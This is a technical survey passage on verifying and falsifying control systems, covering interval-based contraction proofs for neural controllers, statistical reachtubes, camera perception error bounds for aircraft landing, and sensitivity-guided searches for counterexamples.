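The function ln(1 + e^z), called softplus, is a smooth version of the ReLU. Its slope is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which lies between 0 and 1. The slope of π is therefore −σ(−x) − 3σ(x). Since σ(x) and σ(−x) add to 1, this equals −1 − 2σ(x), which lies between −3 and −1, as in the example above.

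Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately and so loses the link between them. For x between −2 and 2, both σ(x) and σ(−x) lie between 0.119 and 0.881. As far as the intervals show, the slope of π could be as high as −4 × 0.119 = −0.477, which would make the closed-loop rate 0.523. Smaller boxes solve the problem:

| States | Interval bound on the rate | True maximum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
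| −2 to 2 | 0.523 | −0.238 | split |
| 0 to 2 | −0.619 | −1.000 | accept |
| −2 to 0 | 0.142 | −0.238 | split |
| −1 to 0 | −0.307 | −0.538 | accept |
| −2 to −1 | −0.089 | −0.238 | accept |

Davydov (2025), in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning*, extends this calculation to several variables and to a contraction metric M(x) that is itself a neural network. For each box of states, the method works as follows:

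1. Pass the box through the network layer by layer to find the lowest and highest input that each unit can receive.
2. Convert these inputs into the lowest and highest slope of each unit. For softplus, the slope rises with the input, so the two ends are enough.
3. Multiply the intervals of slopes by the weight matrices to get an interval for every entry of Dπ.
4. Combine these with intervals for the plant and the metric to bound every entry of the contraction condition, JᵀM + MJ + M', where J is now the Jacobian of the closed loop.
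5. Build one matrix from the worst cases, with upper bounds on the diagonal and the largest absolute values elsewhere. If it has no positive eigenvalue, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise, halve the box along every axis and repeat.

Davydov also uses the positive eigenvalues from the last step as the penalty in training. When the penalty reaches zero, every box has passed, so training produces a proof along with the controller. In the one experiment, a controller with two hidden layers of 16 units balances an inverted pendulum with two state variables. Training began with a tiny region around the upright position and enlarged it each time the penalty reached zero. After 20,000 rounds, the proof covered angles up to 160 degrees from upright in either direction and angular velocities up to 5.33 radians per second. Davydov set the required contraction rate to zero, so the proof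 shows only that distances measured with M never grow.

The pendulum needed at least 16 × 16 = 256 boxes. With 16 divisions per variable, a system with ten variables would have about a trillion. The absolute values in the last step also loosen the bound more as variables are added. A 3 × 3 matrix whose entries are all −1 has no positive eigenvalue, but replacing the off-diagonal entries with their absolute values gives it an eigenvalue of 1. For the corresponding 10 × 10 matrix, the eigenvalue is 8.

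When the centre of the tube is a known trajectory, the intervals that bound the Jacobian's entries can be narrower. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2024), in *A Linear Differential Inclusion for Contraction Analysis to Known Trajectories*, move from the central state to any other state by changing one coordinate at a time, instead of following the straight line between them. The first column of the Jacobian then needs to be bounded only as the first coordinate varies, with the others at their central values. For example, suppose f = x₁x₂, where both variables lie between −1 and 1 and the centre is at zero. The partial derivatives are x₂ and x₁, so both usual intervals are [−1, 1]. If x₁ changes first, x₂ is still zero, so the first interval shrinks to 0. The new intervals are never wider than the usual ones.

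### Training a controller with its certificate

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) scaled the approach to a quadrotor with ten state variables. They trained the controller and the metric together, as Davydov had, but changed two steps that had made the bounds loose.

An exact check can replace the absolute values. The matrix measure for Euclidean distance is the largest value of vᵀAv over all vectors v of length 1. Entry Aᵢⱼ contributes Aᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ to this value, which is largest at the upper end of the entry's interval if vᵢ and vⱼ have the same sign, and at the lower end otherwise. The worst matrix therefore depends only on the signs in v, so it is enough to check one matrix for each pattern of signs. With ten variables, that means 1,024 matrices, whereas checking every combination of interval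 ends would take 2^100, more than 10^30.

The other change rewrites the contraction condition so that uncertain quantities appear fewer times. In one dimension, with the metric written as M = Θ² and a required contraction rate of 0.5, the condition is that 2Θ²J + 2ΘΘ' + Θ² must not be positive. Suppose Θ lies between 0.5 and 1, its rate of change Θ' between −2 and −1.5, and J between −1 and 1. Bounding the terms one by one gives an interval from −5.75 to 1.5, which doesn't establish the condition because it includes positive values. Rewriting the expression as 2Θ(Θ' + Θ(J + 0.5)) gives an interval from −5 to 0, which does.

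The quadrotor's state consists of three positions, three velocities, the thrust and three angles. The certified region covers positions from −10 to 10, velocities from −5 to 5, thrust within a third of its hovering value, roll and pitch up to 22.5 degrees and yaw up to 90 degrees. Harapanahalli and colleagues split this region only along roll and pitch, into 100 boxes. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer with one graphics card and produced a controller with two hidden layers of 32 units and a metric in which distances shrink at a rate of at least 0.1.

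To follow a planned path, the quadrotor adds a correction to the planned command, namely the difference between the network's outputs at the actual and the planned state. The theorem then bounds how far it can stray. The eigenvalues of M lie between 1 and 50, so converting from the metric to ordinary distance costs a factor of √50, or 7.07:

‖ξ(x,t) − ξ(y,t)‖ ≤ 7.07 e^(−0.1t) ‖x − y‖.

This discrepancy function falls below the starting distance only after about 20 seconds, and it is valid only while the tube stays inside the certified region. A quadrotor hovering at the region's centre reaches the nearest boundary if it tilts by 0.393 radians. The simplest test that Harapanahalli and colleagues give for staying inside uses balls in ordinary distance. It covers only starts within 0.393/7.07 = 0.056 of the hovering state, with all ten variables on the same scale. A test that used the metric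 directly might cover many more starts, but it is much harder to compute.

Harapanahalli and colleagues simulated the quadrotor from random starting points across the whole region. Some trajectories left the region and the controller brought them back, but the theorem does not cover those trajectories. The researchers leave it to future work to prove that trajectories stay in the region and to limit the size of the commands.

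### Statistical tubes for neural differential equations

Interval bounds on neural differential equations, in which a network computes the rate of change, tend to become useless after a short time, and a series of tools has gradually replaced them with sampling. LRT-NG, described in *Lagrangian Reachtubes* (2020), bounds the sensitivity matrix with interval arithmetic and gives a deterministic guarantee. The sampling algorithm in *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* still uses interval arithmetic to compute how much of the initial ball's surface each sample covers. In *GoTube*, Gruenbacher, Lechner and colleagues (2022) implemented that algorithm and found it too slow even for a simple car model. Their tool, GoTube, estimates the coverage from the samples instead.

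At each time step, GoTube finds the largest distance m between the central trajectory and any sampled one, and sets the tube's radius slightly larger than m, usually to 1.1m. It then works out how far a start can be from each sampled start before its trajectory could reach the edge of the tube. Suppose the trajectory from a sampled start is a distance d from the central trajectory, and the norm of its sensitivity matrix is λ. If this norm changes by at most Δ per unit of distance between starts, it is at most λ + Δr for starts within r of the sample. Their trajectories are then at most d + (λ + Δr)r from the central trajectory. Setting this equal to 1.1m gives the radius r of the patch, or cap, that the sample covers.

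For m = 1, λ = 2 and Δ = 5, a sample with d = 0.8 covers a cap of radius 0.116. The sample that moved furthest, with d = 1, covers a cap of radius 0.045. GoTube adds samples until the caps cover enough of the surface for the chosen confidence. The cap radii, and therefore the confidence, depend on Δ, which GoTube estimates from differences between the samples.

Gruenbacher and colleagues tested GoTube on a cart that balances a pole, controlled by one of two recurrent neural networks. GoTube produced tubes for 10 seconds with both networks. LRT-NG reached 1 second with one and 0.35 seconds with the other, but failed at 10 seconds with both. Flow* failed even at the shorter times. On the simple car model, the deterministic tubes became too wide to be useful after about 20 seconds, while GoTube continued to 40 seconds, using 20,000 samples and an hour of computing. GoTube is less useful on easy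 problems. For a robot arm over a short time, its tube had about three times the volume of LRT-NG's. The number of samples it needs also grows quickly with the number of state variables.

The comparison is between a statistical guarantee and a proof. GoTube's convergence theorem also applies only to individual time steps, not the whole tube. *TubeDAgger* needs much less certainty because it uses its tube only to decide when the expert intervenes. With a confidence setting of 80%, it reduced the number of handovers in four simulated tasks, including ones with a walking robot and a double pendulum.

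### Cameras and sets of possible errors

A camera-based controller receives an estimate of the state x that software computes from an image, and a small change in the state can change this estimate abruptly. If a runway marking leaves the frame or glare hides it, the software loses a point it was using to work out the aircraft's position. Bounding this effect from equations would require a bound on how every pixel changes with the camera's position, and no usable bound of that kind exists for images in general. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) adds that verification tools scale poorly to individual pixels, particularly when the network's output feeds back into the motion.

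*Abstract Rendering* (2025) is a partial exception. It works on scenes made of Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs fitted to photographs, often more than 100,000 per scene. It computes a set that contains every image the scene could produce over a continuous range of camera positions. A proof based on that set would apply to the reconstructed scene, and to the real one only as far as the reconstruction is accurate.

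The usual approach replaces the camera and its software with a set of possible errors, so that the controller receives x + e for some unknown e in the set. The error then acts as a disturbance, and the input-to-state bounds apply. For example, in the system x' = x + π(x), if the state estimate is wrong by up to 0.1 and the slope of π is at most 3 in size, the command is wrong by up to 0.3. If the slope always lies between −3 and −2, the closed loop contracts at a rate of at least 1, and the error adds at most 0.3 to the tube's radius however long the system runs. If the slope can be as weak as −1, the contraction rate may be zero, and the bound on the radius then grows by 0.3 every second.

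Perception errors often depend strongly on the state. For example, a distant runway is harder to locate because it occupies only a few pixels. A single error set for all states must therefore be large enough to cover the state with the worst errors. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead divides the states into regions and uses conformal prediction to find an error bound for each. A genetic algorithm chooses the regions that give the tightest bounds. When a tube overlaps several regions, the analysis has to follow a branch for each one. It merges branches to limit their number, which makes the tube somewhat wider. The earlier *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds* tested the idea on a car that must climb out of a valley, and the reachable sets were much smaller than with error bounds that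 depend only on time.

### Landing an aircraft by camera

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) works through a complete example in which a simulated aircraft lands using a camera. The aircraft has six state variables. It starts its approach 2.3 kilometres from the touchdown point at a height of 120 metres, and descends at 3 degrees. A neural network finds known points on the runway in the camera image, and a geometric calculation uses them to estimate the aircraft's position and orientation. To land safely, the aircraft must stay inside a corridor that narrows towards the runway. The brightness of the light and the angle of the sun are uncertain, each within a given range.

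They fitted the error set to 40,000 samples of states, lighting conditions and the resulting estimates. For each state, one regression predicts the average estimate, and another predicts a radius around it within which at least 90% of the estimates should fall. The Verse tool then computed a tube that allows for every error in the set. Whenever the tube left the corridor, the algorithm split the starting states, discarded the lighting conditions with the worst estimates and refitted the error set.

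After 12 rounds, the tube stayed inside the corridor under the remaining lighting conditions. With the sun at certain angles, the software worked in dim surroundings but failed in nearly normal light, because glare made the runway too bright. In 30 new simulations under the remaining conditions, the aircraft always stayed in the corridor. Under the rejected conditions, it left the corridor in 8 of 10 simulations.

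The proof assumes that every estimate lies in the error set, but in the 30 safe landings, 410 of about 30,000 estimates fell outside it, an average of nearly 14 per landing. One of those trajectories also left the computed tube, which a valid proof would have ruled out. The landings were probably safe because a brief error moves an aircraft very little, but the tube calculation doesn't account for this.

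Even the 90% figure is less certain than it appears. Li and colleagues use an inequality that gives 99.9% confidence for an error set chosen before seeing the data, but they fit the set to the same data. Testing the set on new samples, with each whole landing counted as one sample, would fix this, as it would for DryVR's fitted line. The error set would have to be larger to pass that test, and the wider tube might no longer fit in the corridor.

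The same method worked on a racing drone with 12 state variables, but the drone's vision software was so sensitive that Li and colleagues required the error set to contain only 70% of the estimates. All 20 test flights under the accepted conditions stayed in the tube, and 19 of 20 under other conditions broke the safety requirement. In both cases, the percentages apply only to states and lighting drawn in the same way as the samples. Li and colleagues describe data that differ from the samples in this way as an open problem. An example would be a real runway in weather that the simulator never produced.

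## Using sensitivity to search for counterexamples

No bound, however tight, can prove an unsafe system safe. An engineer who suspects a fault can instead search directly for a trajectory that violates the requirement, which is called falsification. Simulating from a candidate starting state shows whether it leads to a violation, so a poor guess wastes a run but can't produce a false alarm about the simulated system. The sensitivity matrix is too weak to prove safety by itself, but it can guide this search, which can work without a guaranteed bound as long as it has a good direction in which to change the starting state.

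### From a gap to a better start

Suppose we want a trajectory of x' = x² that reaches 3 at t = 0.5. The trajectory from 1 reaches only 2, which leaves a gap of 1. Its sensitivity at that time is 4, so a small increase in the start raises the end by about four times as much. Dividing the gap by the sensitivity gives a change of 0.25, and repeating the step from the new start corrects most of the remaining error:

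| Start | State at t = 0.5 | Gap to 3 | Sensitivity | Next start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 1.25 | 3.3333 | −0.3333 | 7.111 | 1.2031 |
| 1.2031 | 3.0196 | −0.0196 | 6.299 | 1.20001 |

The exact answer is 1.2. The search is Newton's method, which converges very quickly once it is close to a solution. With several state variables and a target state z, the search solves s(t)v = z − ξ(x,t) for the change v and simulates again from x + v.

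The same sensitivity of 4 led to a false "safe" verdict earlier, when the starts lay between 0.8 and 1.2 and every state from 2.9 upwards was unsafe. A search for counterexamples can begin with the same simulation, which ended 0.9 below the unsafe states. To try to reach 2.9, it moves the start up by 0.9/4 = 0.225, to 1.225. That is above the highest allowed start, so the search simulates from 1.2 instead. This second trajectory ends at 3.0, which is a real violation.

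### When the basic step breaks down

The equation for v may have no sensible solution when the sensitivity matrix is nearly singular, meaning that some changes to the starting state have almost no effect on the final state. This happens with the braking front car, where changing the starting acceleration by 1 metre per second squared changes the acceleration 5 seconds later by only about 0.00005. The basic step divides by this small effect, so to correct a final acceleration that is off by 1, it would change the starting acceleration by more than 20,000.

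Multiplying by the transpose of the matrix avoids the division. If w is the gap, the search changes the start by c·s(t)ᵀw for some small c > 0, which moves the final state by about c·s(t)s(t)ᵀw. The component of this movement along w is proportional to ‖s(t)ᵀw‖², which is never negative, so a small enough step doesn't lead away from the target. If the car's final position is off by 10 metres and its final acceleration by 1, s(t)ᵀw is about (10, 50, 22.5). Almost all of this comes from the gap in position, which the search can close. Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this step, which is gradient descent on the distance to the target. Gradient descent usually needs more steps than Newton's method. The right c isn't known in advance, so when a step fails to bring the trajectory closer, they shorten the step and try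 again.

The time of the violation is usually unknown too. Yaghoubi and Fainekos find when the current trajectory is closest to the unsafe set and which unsafe state is nearest to it then. They keep both fixed for one step of the search. If the new trajectory is closer to that state at that time, its minimum distance from the unsafe set is also smaller than the previous trajectory's, even if it comes closest at a different time.

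If a step leaves the initial set, the search can move each out-of-range coordinate back to the nearest end of its range, as in the example above. It may then move along the boundary towards a better start.

In a hybrid system, the sensitivity matrix needs a correction at each switch, and the step is reliable only if the new trajectory goes through the same sequence of modes as the old one. If a trajectory never enters the mode that contains the unsafe set, Yaghoubi and Fainekos aim at the guard that leads towards that mode.

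### Exploring inputs and parameters

Disturbances make the search much larger, because an input can change at every time step. Even with two possible values at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million input signals. *Sensitive State-Space Exploration* (Dang, Donzé and colleagues, 2008) therefore combined sensitivity with a method from robot path planning that grows a tree of trajectories. In each round, the program picks a goal state, preferably in a region that the tree has covered thinly. It then finds the nearest state in the tree and simulates one more step from there, using the input that leads closest to the goal.

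When a new state comes close to the bad set, the program computes how sensitive that state is to the starting state and to each input along the path. It uses these sensitivities to estimate the states that neighbouring starts and inputs would lead to. If the estimated states overlap the bad set, it reports that the system is "not robustly safe".

On a model of a car with five state variables, the program returned "not robustly safe" after 7,643 rounds, while the tree alone took 20,751 rounds to find a violation. On a linear system with 200 state variables, the program took 125 rounds, and the tree alone found no violation in 50,000. The comparison gives the version with sensitivity an advantage, because "not robustly safe" is a weaker result than a violation and doesn't include a specific start and input that lead to the bad set. Dang and colleagues suggested refining the overlap to find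 such a start and input, but left this for later work.

*Parameter Synthesis for Hybrid Systems with an Application to Simulink Models* (Donzé, Krogh and Rajhans, 2009) uses sensitivity to find which parameter values are safe. Its algorithm applies the simulate-and-split loop to the range of parameters, with estimated tubes. It labels a piece of the range safe if the estimated states avoid the bad set, and unsafe if at some moment they all lie inside it. It splits the remaining pieces until they are smaller than a chosen size.

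The estimates aren't true bounds, so the algorithm also compares each piece's estimate with the one from the larger piece it came from. If the two may differ by more than a set tolerance, the algorithm leaves the piece undecided. For example, in the system x' = x² at t = 0.5, with the starting value as the parameter, the run from 1.0 has a sensitivity of 4, which gives an estimate of 2.4 for a start of 1.1. The run from 1.1 reaches 2.444, with a sensitivity of 4.94. For a piece of width 0.2 around 1.1, the algorithm's error figure is 0.044 + 0.94 × 0.2, or about 0.23. The actual error at the top of that piece is 0.06. The algorithm overestimates the error here, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in every case.

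Donzé and colleagues tested the algorithm on a model of a small quadcopter that had to cross a hill. They varied its initial speed and the strength of its climb command. The algorithm ran 3,642 simulations in 55 seconds, most of them near the curve that separates crashes from safe flights. A full grid with the same resolution would have needed 262,144 simulations. The reduction shrinks as the number of parameters grows, because each split makes more pieces, reaching 1,024 with ten parameters.

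They built the algorithm into Breach, a Matlab toolbox that can analyse models made in Simulink, a program for drawing control systems as block diagrams. Breach converts the diagram to C code and passes it to the CVODES solver. Researchers still use Breach in 2026, mainly to evaluate the robustness of temporal requirements.

### Descending on the robustness value

The same step can reduce a temporal requirement's robustness value, which is negative when a trajectory violates the requirement. For any trajectory, one simple condition at one moment determines this value. Yaghoubi and Fainekos treat the states that violate that condition as the unsafe set and move the trajectory towards them, which usually lowers the value.

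They tried this on a model of blood glucose in diabetic patients, in which the starting state and two properties of the patient were uncertain. The requirement set limits on the glucose level in three successive periods. The first trajectory met it with a robustness value of 0.83. Gradient descent lowered the value to −0.02, mostly by moving one of the patient's properties to the end of its allowed range.

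Gradient descent finds only the nearest low point, so Yaghoubi and Fainekos combined it with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape dead ends. They tested the combination on a vehicle with two off-centre thrusters, searching over 24 unknowns for a run that reaches a goal while avoiding two obstacles. Such a run violates the requirement that no run does this. With 100 simulations per attempt, annealing alone succeeded in 4 of 150 attempts, and the combination succeeded in 16. The gradient is most useful once the random search has found a promising region. Among attempts in which annealing had already found a robustness value of 2.5 or less, adding descent raised the success rate from 13% to 39%.

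Gradient-based search is still not the standard approach. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) explains that many tools search without derivatives because the robustness value is generally neither smooth nor convex. The value has a kink wherever a different moment or condition begins to determine it, and a local minimum may be far from any violation.

### NeuralExplorer and NExG

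A black-box simulator doesn't provide the sensitivity matrix, so Goyal and Duggirala (2020), in *NeuralExplorer*, trained two neural networks for each system on sample trajectories. One predicts how far the state at time t moves when the start moves by v. The other predicts the inverse sensitivity, which is the change in the start that moves the state at time t by v. The inverse sensitivity is exactly the step the search needs, even when v is large. For x' = x² with the state at 2 and v = 1, it is 0.2, while the basic step is 0.25.

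Every pair of trajectories provides training examples. If one run goes from x to p in time t and another goes from y to q in the same time, then moving the state at time t from p to q requires changing the initial state by y − x. Goyal and Duggirala typically used 30 or 50 trajectories per system. Fifty trajectories make 1,225 pairs, and each pair provides an example for every sampled time. Parts of trajectories provide further examples. The networks had eight layers of 512 units and took between 10 minutes and almost two hours to train.

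In Goyal and Duggirala's results for 14 test systems, the mean relative error for the inverse sensitivity ranged from 5.7% to 70% and exceeded 20% for five systems. The largest mean error for the forward network was 79%. These results contradict their conclusion that the networks learned both functions with a relative error below 20%.

A search can still work with errors of this size, because each new simulation shows the remaining distance to the target. Suppose the predicted step for x' = x² is always 20% too long. Starting from 1, the search moves to 1.24, 1.192 and then 1.2016, converging on 1.2 with each step leaving a fifth of the previous error. The real searches were less efficient. After five steps, the average remaining distance to the target was between 0.6% and 31% of the initial distance, depending on the system and the target.

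In *NExG*, Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) suggest that this happened because part of the network's error does not shrink as the search approaches its target. For example, if a prediction is always off by 0.01, the search can't settle on the right starting point. NeuralExplorer's training pairs were often far apart, so the networks were trained on few small corrections.

NExG trains on close neighbours instead. For each system, Goyal and colleagues simulated from 40 random starts and from ten more starts very close to each one, 440 runs in all. The network predicts only the direction to move the start, and the program makes the length of the move proportional to the remaining distance. The program can take several steps before running a new simulation to correct its course. On 20 systems with neural-network controllers, training took 8 to 14 minutes and the mean relative error was between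 4.2% and 17%. With at most 30 simulations per search, NExG finished with 0.3% to 3.9% of the initial distance remaining on average, compared with 4.3% to 22.5% for NeuralExplorer.

Goyal and colleagues also prove that the search converges if the predicted steps are accurate enough. With exact predictions, a search that covers half of the remaining gap each time leaves less than a thousandth of the original gap after ten simulations. For inexact predictions, suppose that the distance between any two trajectories at time t is at least η₁ and at most η₂ times their initial distance. Moving the state at time t by w then requires changing the initial state by at most ‖w‖/η₁. A relative error of ε in the predicted change puts the initial state off by at most ε‖w‖/η₁, which grows to at most ε(η₂/η₁)‖w‖ by time t. If ε is below η₁/η₂, this error is smaller than the intended movement, and the gap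 keeps shrinking by at least a fixed factor. Any error that doesn't shrink with the gap limits how close the search is guaranteed to get.

This condition is stricter for some systems than for others. For x' = x² at t = 0.5, with initial states between 0.8 and 1.2, η₁ = 2.78 and η₂ = 6.25, so a relative error of up to 44% is acceptable. For the braking car, some differences grow more than fivefold and others shrink almost to zero, so the permitted error is below 0.001%. Goyal and colleagues warn that convergence can fail badly for chaotic systems.

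The theorem doesn't fully cover NExG. It assumes that every start is allowed and that the predicted step has nearly the right length as well as the right direction, but NExG doesn't learn the length. On x' = x² with a target of 3, suppose the program always moves the start by half the distance from the trajectory's end to the target. The start moves from 1 to 1.5, where the trajectory ends at 6, then to 0, and keeps alternating between 1.5 and 0. With a tenth of the distance, the program converges. The user therefore has to find a suitable fraction by trial.

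Goyal and colleagues then compared NExG with S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool that searches randomly, guided by the robustness value. They ran each tool 250 times on each of the 20 systems. The average number of simulations ranged from 3 to 34 for NExG and from 8 to 150 for S-TaLiRo. The mean robustness of the final trajectory was negative on 17 systems for NExG and on 9 for S-TaLiRo. Some searches may have failed even on systems with a negative mean, and the comparison doesn't include success rates.

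These counts leave out NExG's 440 training runs. On a cruise-control system with six state variables, NExG averaged 15 simulations and S-TaLiRo used all 150 it was allowed. Counting only simulations, but including the training runs, NExG needs fewer in total from the fourth search onward. On the first system in the comparison, NExG averaged 3 simulations and S-TaLiRo 12, so NExG would need 49 searches to make up for its training. Goyal and colleagues argue that the network describes the system in general, so an engineer can reuse it for other unsafe sets. The unsafe sets in the test were also small boxes that restricted every state variable. Such targets suit a method that steers towards a single state and are hard to hit at random.

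The two approaches can also be combined. In one case, S-TaLiRo found no violation in 100 simulations. NExG then started from S-TaLiRo's best trajectory and found a violation in its fourth simulation.

### Differentiable simulators and recent work

Newer simulators can often compute gradients themselves. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes differentiable simulators, which usually obtain derivatives by automatic differentiation. In the most common form, the program records every operation during a run and then works backwards from the result. Frameworks such as JAX, Taichi and NVIDIA Warp generate the code for this backward pass. Like the adjoint methods, it gives the gradient of only one number at a time, but that is enough for falsification, which needs only the gradient of the robustness value or of the distance to a collision.

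Conditions and switches in the simulator's code are an obstacle to gradient-based search. *PRISMA* (2026), which fits a differentiable simulation to recorded car journeys, replaces them with smooth approximations. For a system whose speed jumps from 1 to 3 at x = 1, one could use the speed 1 + 2/(1 + e^(−k(x−1))), which rises steeply around x = 1 if k is large. The gradient is then computed for the smoothed system, so any violation needs checking in the original one. *Autonomous Vehicle Path Planning by Searching With Differentiable Simulation* (2025) uses gradients through a driving simulator to choose better actions for a car. A falsifier would use similar gradients to make the outcome worse.

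In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) used gradients to search for movements of another car that would cause a collision. They tested two driving systems, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, which plan a path from camera images. A direct gradient would have to pass through the program that renders these images, which takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor for one 5-second scene. They bypassed the images with a small network that converts the true positions of cars and lanes into the signals the planner normally receives from the vision part of the system. Gradients pass through the original planner and a simple model of the other car's motion to that car's steering and acceleration.

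The search took about 30 processor-hours for 50 scenes. Seyam and colleagues estimate that a search without gradients, using the real system and rendered images, would have taken about 4,300. To avoid finding the same failure repeatedly, they kept the best attack for each combination of approach angle and timing, then chose the closest encounter from each original traffic scene. They also discarded the 15% of attacks that no driver could have escaped.

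Further training on the 50 scenes cut SparseDrive's collision rate in a separate simulated test from 28.0% to 12.2%, and DiffusionDrive's from 37.5% to 19.2%. Bypassing the images was reasonable because the vision part had detected the other car in about 96% of the original collisions, but the approach would miss failures of the vision part. The failures were partly specific to each system. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell by 18.3 percentage points after training on scenes made for it, but by only 6.7 after training on scenes made for SparseDrive.

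For black-box systems, researchers now also learn a model of the dynamics and search it for counterexamples. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) fit a neural differential equation to the runs so far, convert it into a formula, and use that to compute the input that minimises the robustness value. They then test this input on the real system. If it causes no violation, they add the run to the training data and repeat.

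To obtain gradients, they replace the minimum of several values aᵢ with −(1/k) ln Σ e^(−k·aᵢ) and treat maxima similarly. They set k = 2, which makes the approximation coarse. For two values of 0.3, it gives −0.047 instead of 0.3, so a satisfied requirement can look violated. The test on the real system catches such errors.

Kötz and colleagues tested the method on a levitating magnet with a neural-network controller, running ten searches per requirement with at most ten rounds each. For two requirements, every search found a violation within four rounds. For a third, harder requirement, six of the ten searches found one. In the abstract, they claim the method needs orders of magnitude fewer experiments than tools that don't model the dynamics, but in the conclusion they claim only that it needs roughly as many or fewer than other tools on the two easier requirements. The magnet has no mode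 switches, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles them.

Much of the work on autonomous driving still does not use gradients. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists reinforcement learning, importance sampling and fuzzing, a form of automated random testing, as the main kinds of adversarial search. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) treats a commercial driving system as a black box and searches for errors in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle that cause the system to fail. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to find dangerous starting arrangements of traffic, and reports that these arrangements mainly expose one driving system's faults and do not carry over to other systems.

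### What a failed search shows

A search that finds no violation does not prove that a system is safe. Suppose a ball may be launched at any angle from 30 to 65 degrees and must travel at least 80% of its maximum range. Every angle above about 63.4 degrees violates this requirement. But if gradient descent starts below 45 degrees and minimises the distance travelled, it moves towards 30 degrees and stops there, where the ball still travels 86.6% of its maximum range. In Yaghoubi and Fainekos's test with the thrusters, 16 of the 150 combined searches found a violation and the other 134 found none.

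Proving safety requires tubes with guaranteed radii that together cover the initial set, or an equivalent bound for every start, so a failed search is not enough by itself. For x' = x² with starts from 0.8 to 1.2, let states of 3.2 and above be unsafe. A search from 1.0 moves to the highest allowed start, 1.2, and fails because that run reaches only 3.0 at t = 0.5. The sensitivity is known to be positive, so by the corner rule no other start can end higher, and this last run proves that the system is safe up to t = 0.5.

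## How many simulations are needed, and when another method is better

The number of simulations needed for a proof with tubes depends above all on how many starting values are uncertain. With n uncertain values, halving the radius of every ball replaces each ball with 2^n smaller ones. Three halvings therefore turn one ball into 4,096 when n is 4 and into 2,097,152 when n is 7. Fan and Mitra's program took about 0.06 seconds per simulation on an aircraft model with seven state variables, so two million simulations would take about a day and a half.

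The balls must be smaller when the margin is smaller or trajectories separate faster. Suppose each of the n starting values can differ from its central value by up to R, distances grow by at most a factor of G, and the reachable set is a distance r from the unsafe set. The balls then need a radius of about r/G, and covering the initial set takes about (GR/r)^n of them. With R = 1, r = 0.1 and G = 1, this requires 10 balls per variable, or ten million for seven variables. With G = e, it requires 28 per variable, or 13.5 billion for seven variables.

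### What selective splitting saves

These counts assume that the verifier splits every ball, but the refinement loop splits only undecided ones, and usually only part of the initial set leads close to unsafe states. With seven variables, if only the ball in one corner stays undecided in each round, three rounds of splitting take 1 + 3 × 128 = 385 simulations. If the undecided balls cover a whole face of the initial set, their number grows 64-fold per round, and the total is 532,609.

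Fan and Mitra measured the effect on their aircraft by enlarging the initial set while keeping the unsafe set fixed. The aircraft was safe for 10 seconds in every case:

| Diameter of the initial set | Simulations | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.24 |
| 36 | 129 | 8.3 |
| 40 | 257 | 16 |
| 46 | 6,465 | 415 |
| 50 | 24,001 | 1,518 |

Going from 40 to 50 multiplies the volume of a seven-dimensional ball by 4.8, but it multiplied the number of simulations by 93, so the extra volume explains little of the increase. A larger initial set probably also brings the reachable set closer to the unsafe states, so the balls near those states have to be smaller.

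Every count in the table is one more than a multiple of 64, which suggests that each split halved the ranges of six of the seven variables. If so, the last case took 375 splits, at least 310 of them on balls produced by two or more earlier splits. Splitting every ball to the same depth would have taken at least 266,305 simulations, so selective splitting avoided more than 90% of them.

By the same arithmetic, halving all 28 variables of the helicopter model just once would give 268 million balls, yet the program needed only 585 simulations. That is 1 + 8 + 64 + 512, the total for three full rounds of splitting in three variables. The number of simulations needed therefore depends more on how many variables the verifier has to split than on how many the system has.

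### A limit for random endpoints

The number of random simulations needed still grows exponentially if their final states are the only evidence. Liu and colleagues proved this in October 2026 for estimating the reachable set at a single time T. The method simulates N randomly chosen starting states up to T and keeps only the endpoints. The estimate should be within distance r of the true set, meaning that every reachable state is within r of the estimate and every state in the estimate is within r of a reachable one.

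Four quantities determine how many samples this takes:

- R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the initial set.
- μ bounds the rate at which trajectories separate, so distances grow by at most e^(μT). It can be negative, like the rate b from the Jacobian.
- κ describes how sharp the corners of the initial set are. It is the smallest share of a small ball, centred anywhere in the set, that lies inside the set. For a square it is 1/4, and for a box in n dimensions it is 2^(−n).
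- ρ is the lowest sampling density relative to uniform sampling, for which it equals 1.

In the worst case, the number of samples must grow roughly as (e^(μT)R/r)^n/(ρκ). The earlier conference paper used the Lipschitz constant instead of μ, so it could not show that contraction makes the problem easier. The paper also excluded initial sets with outward corners, such as boxes.

The following argument shows why about that many samples are enough. Suppose a start x leads to a reachable state y. Every start within e^(−μT)r/2 of x ends within r/2 of y, so a random run ends within r/2 of y with a probability q of at least ρκ(e^(−μT)r/(2R))^n. If M balls of radius r/2 cover the reachable set, all N runs miss a given ball with probability at most (1 − q)^N ≤ e^(−qN), so the probability that some ball stays empty is at most M·e^(−qN). This bound is at most a chosen risk δ once N reaches ln(M/δ)/q.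 If no ball is empty, every reachable state is within r of an endpoint, because it is within r/2 of a ball's centre and that centre is within r/2 of an endpoint.

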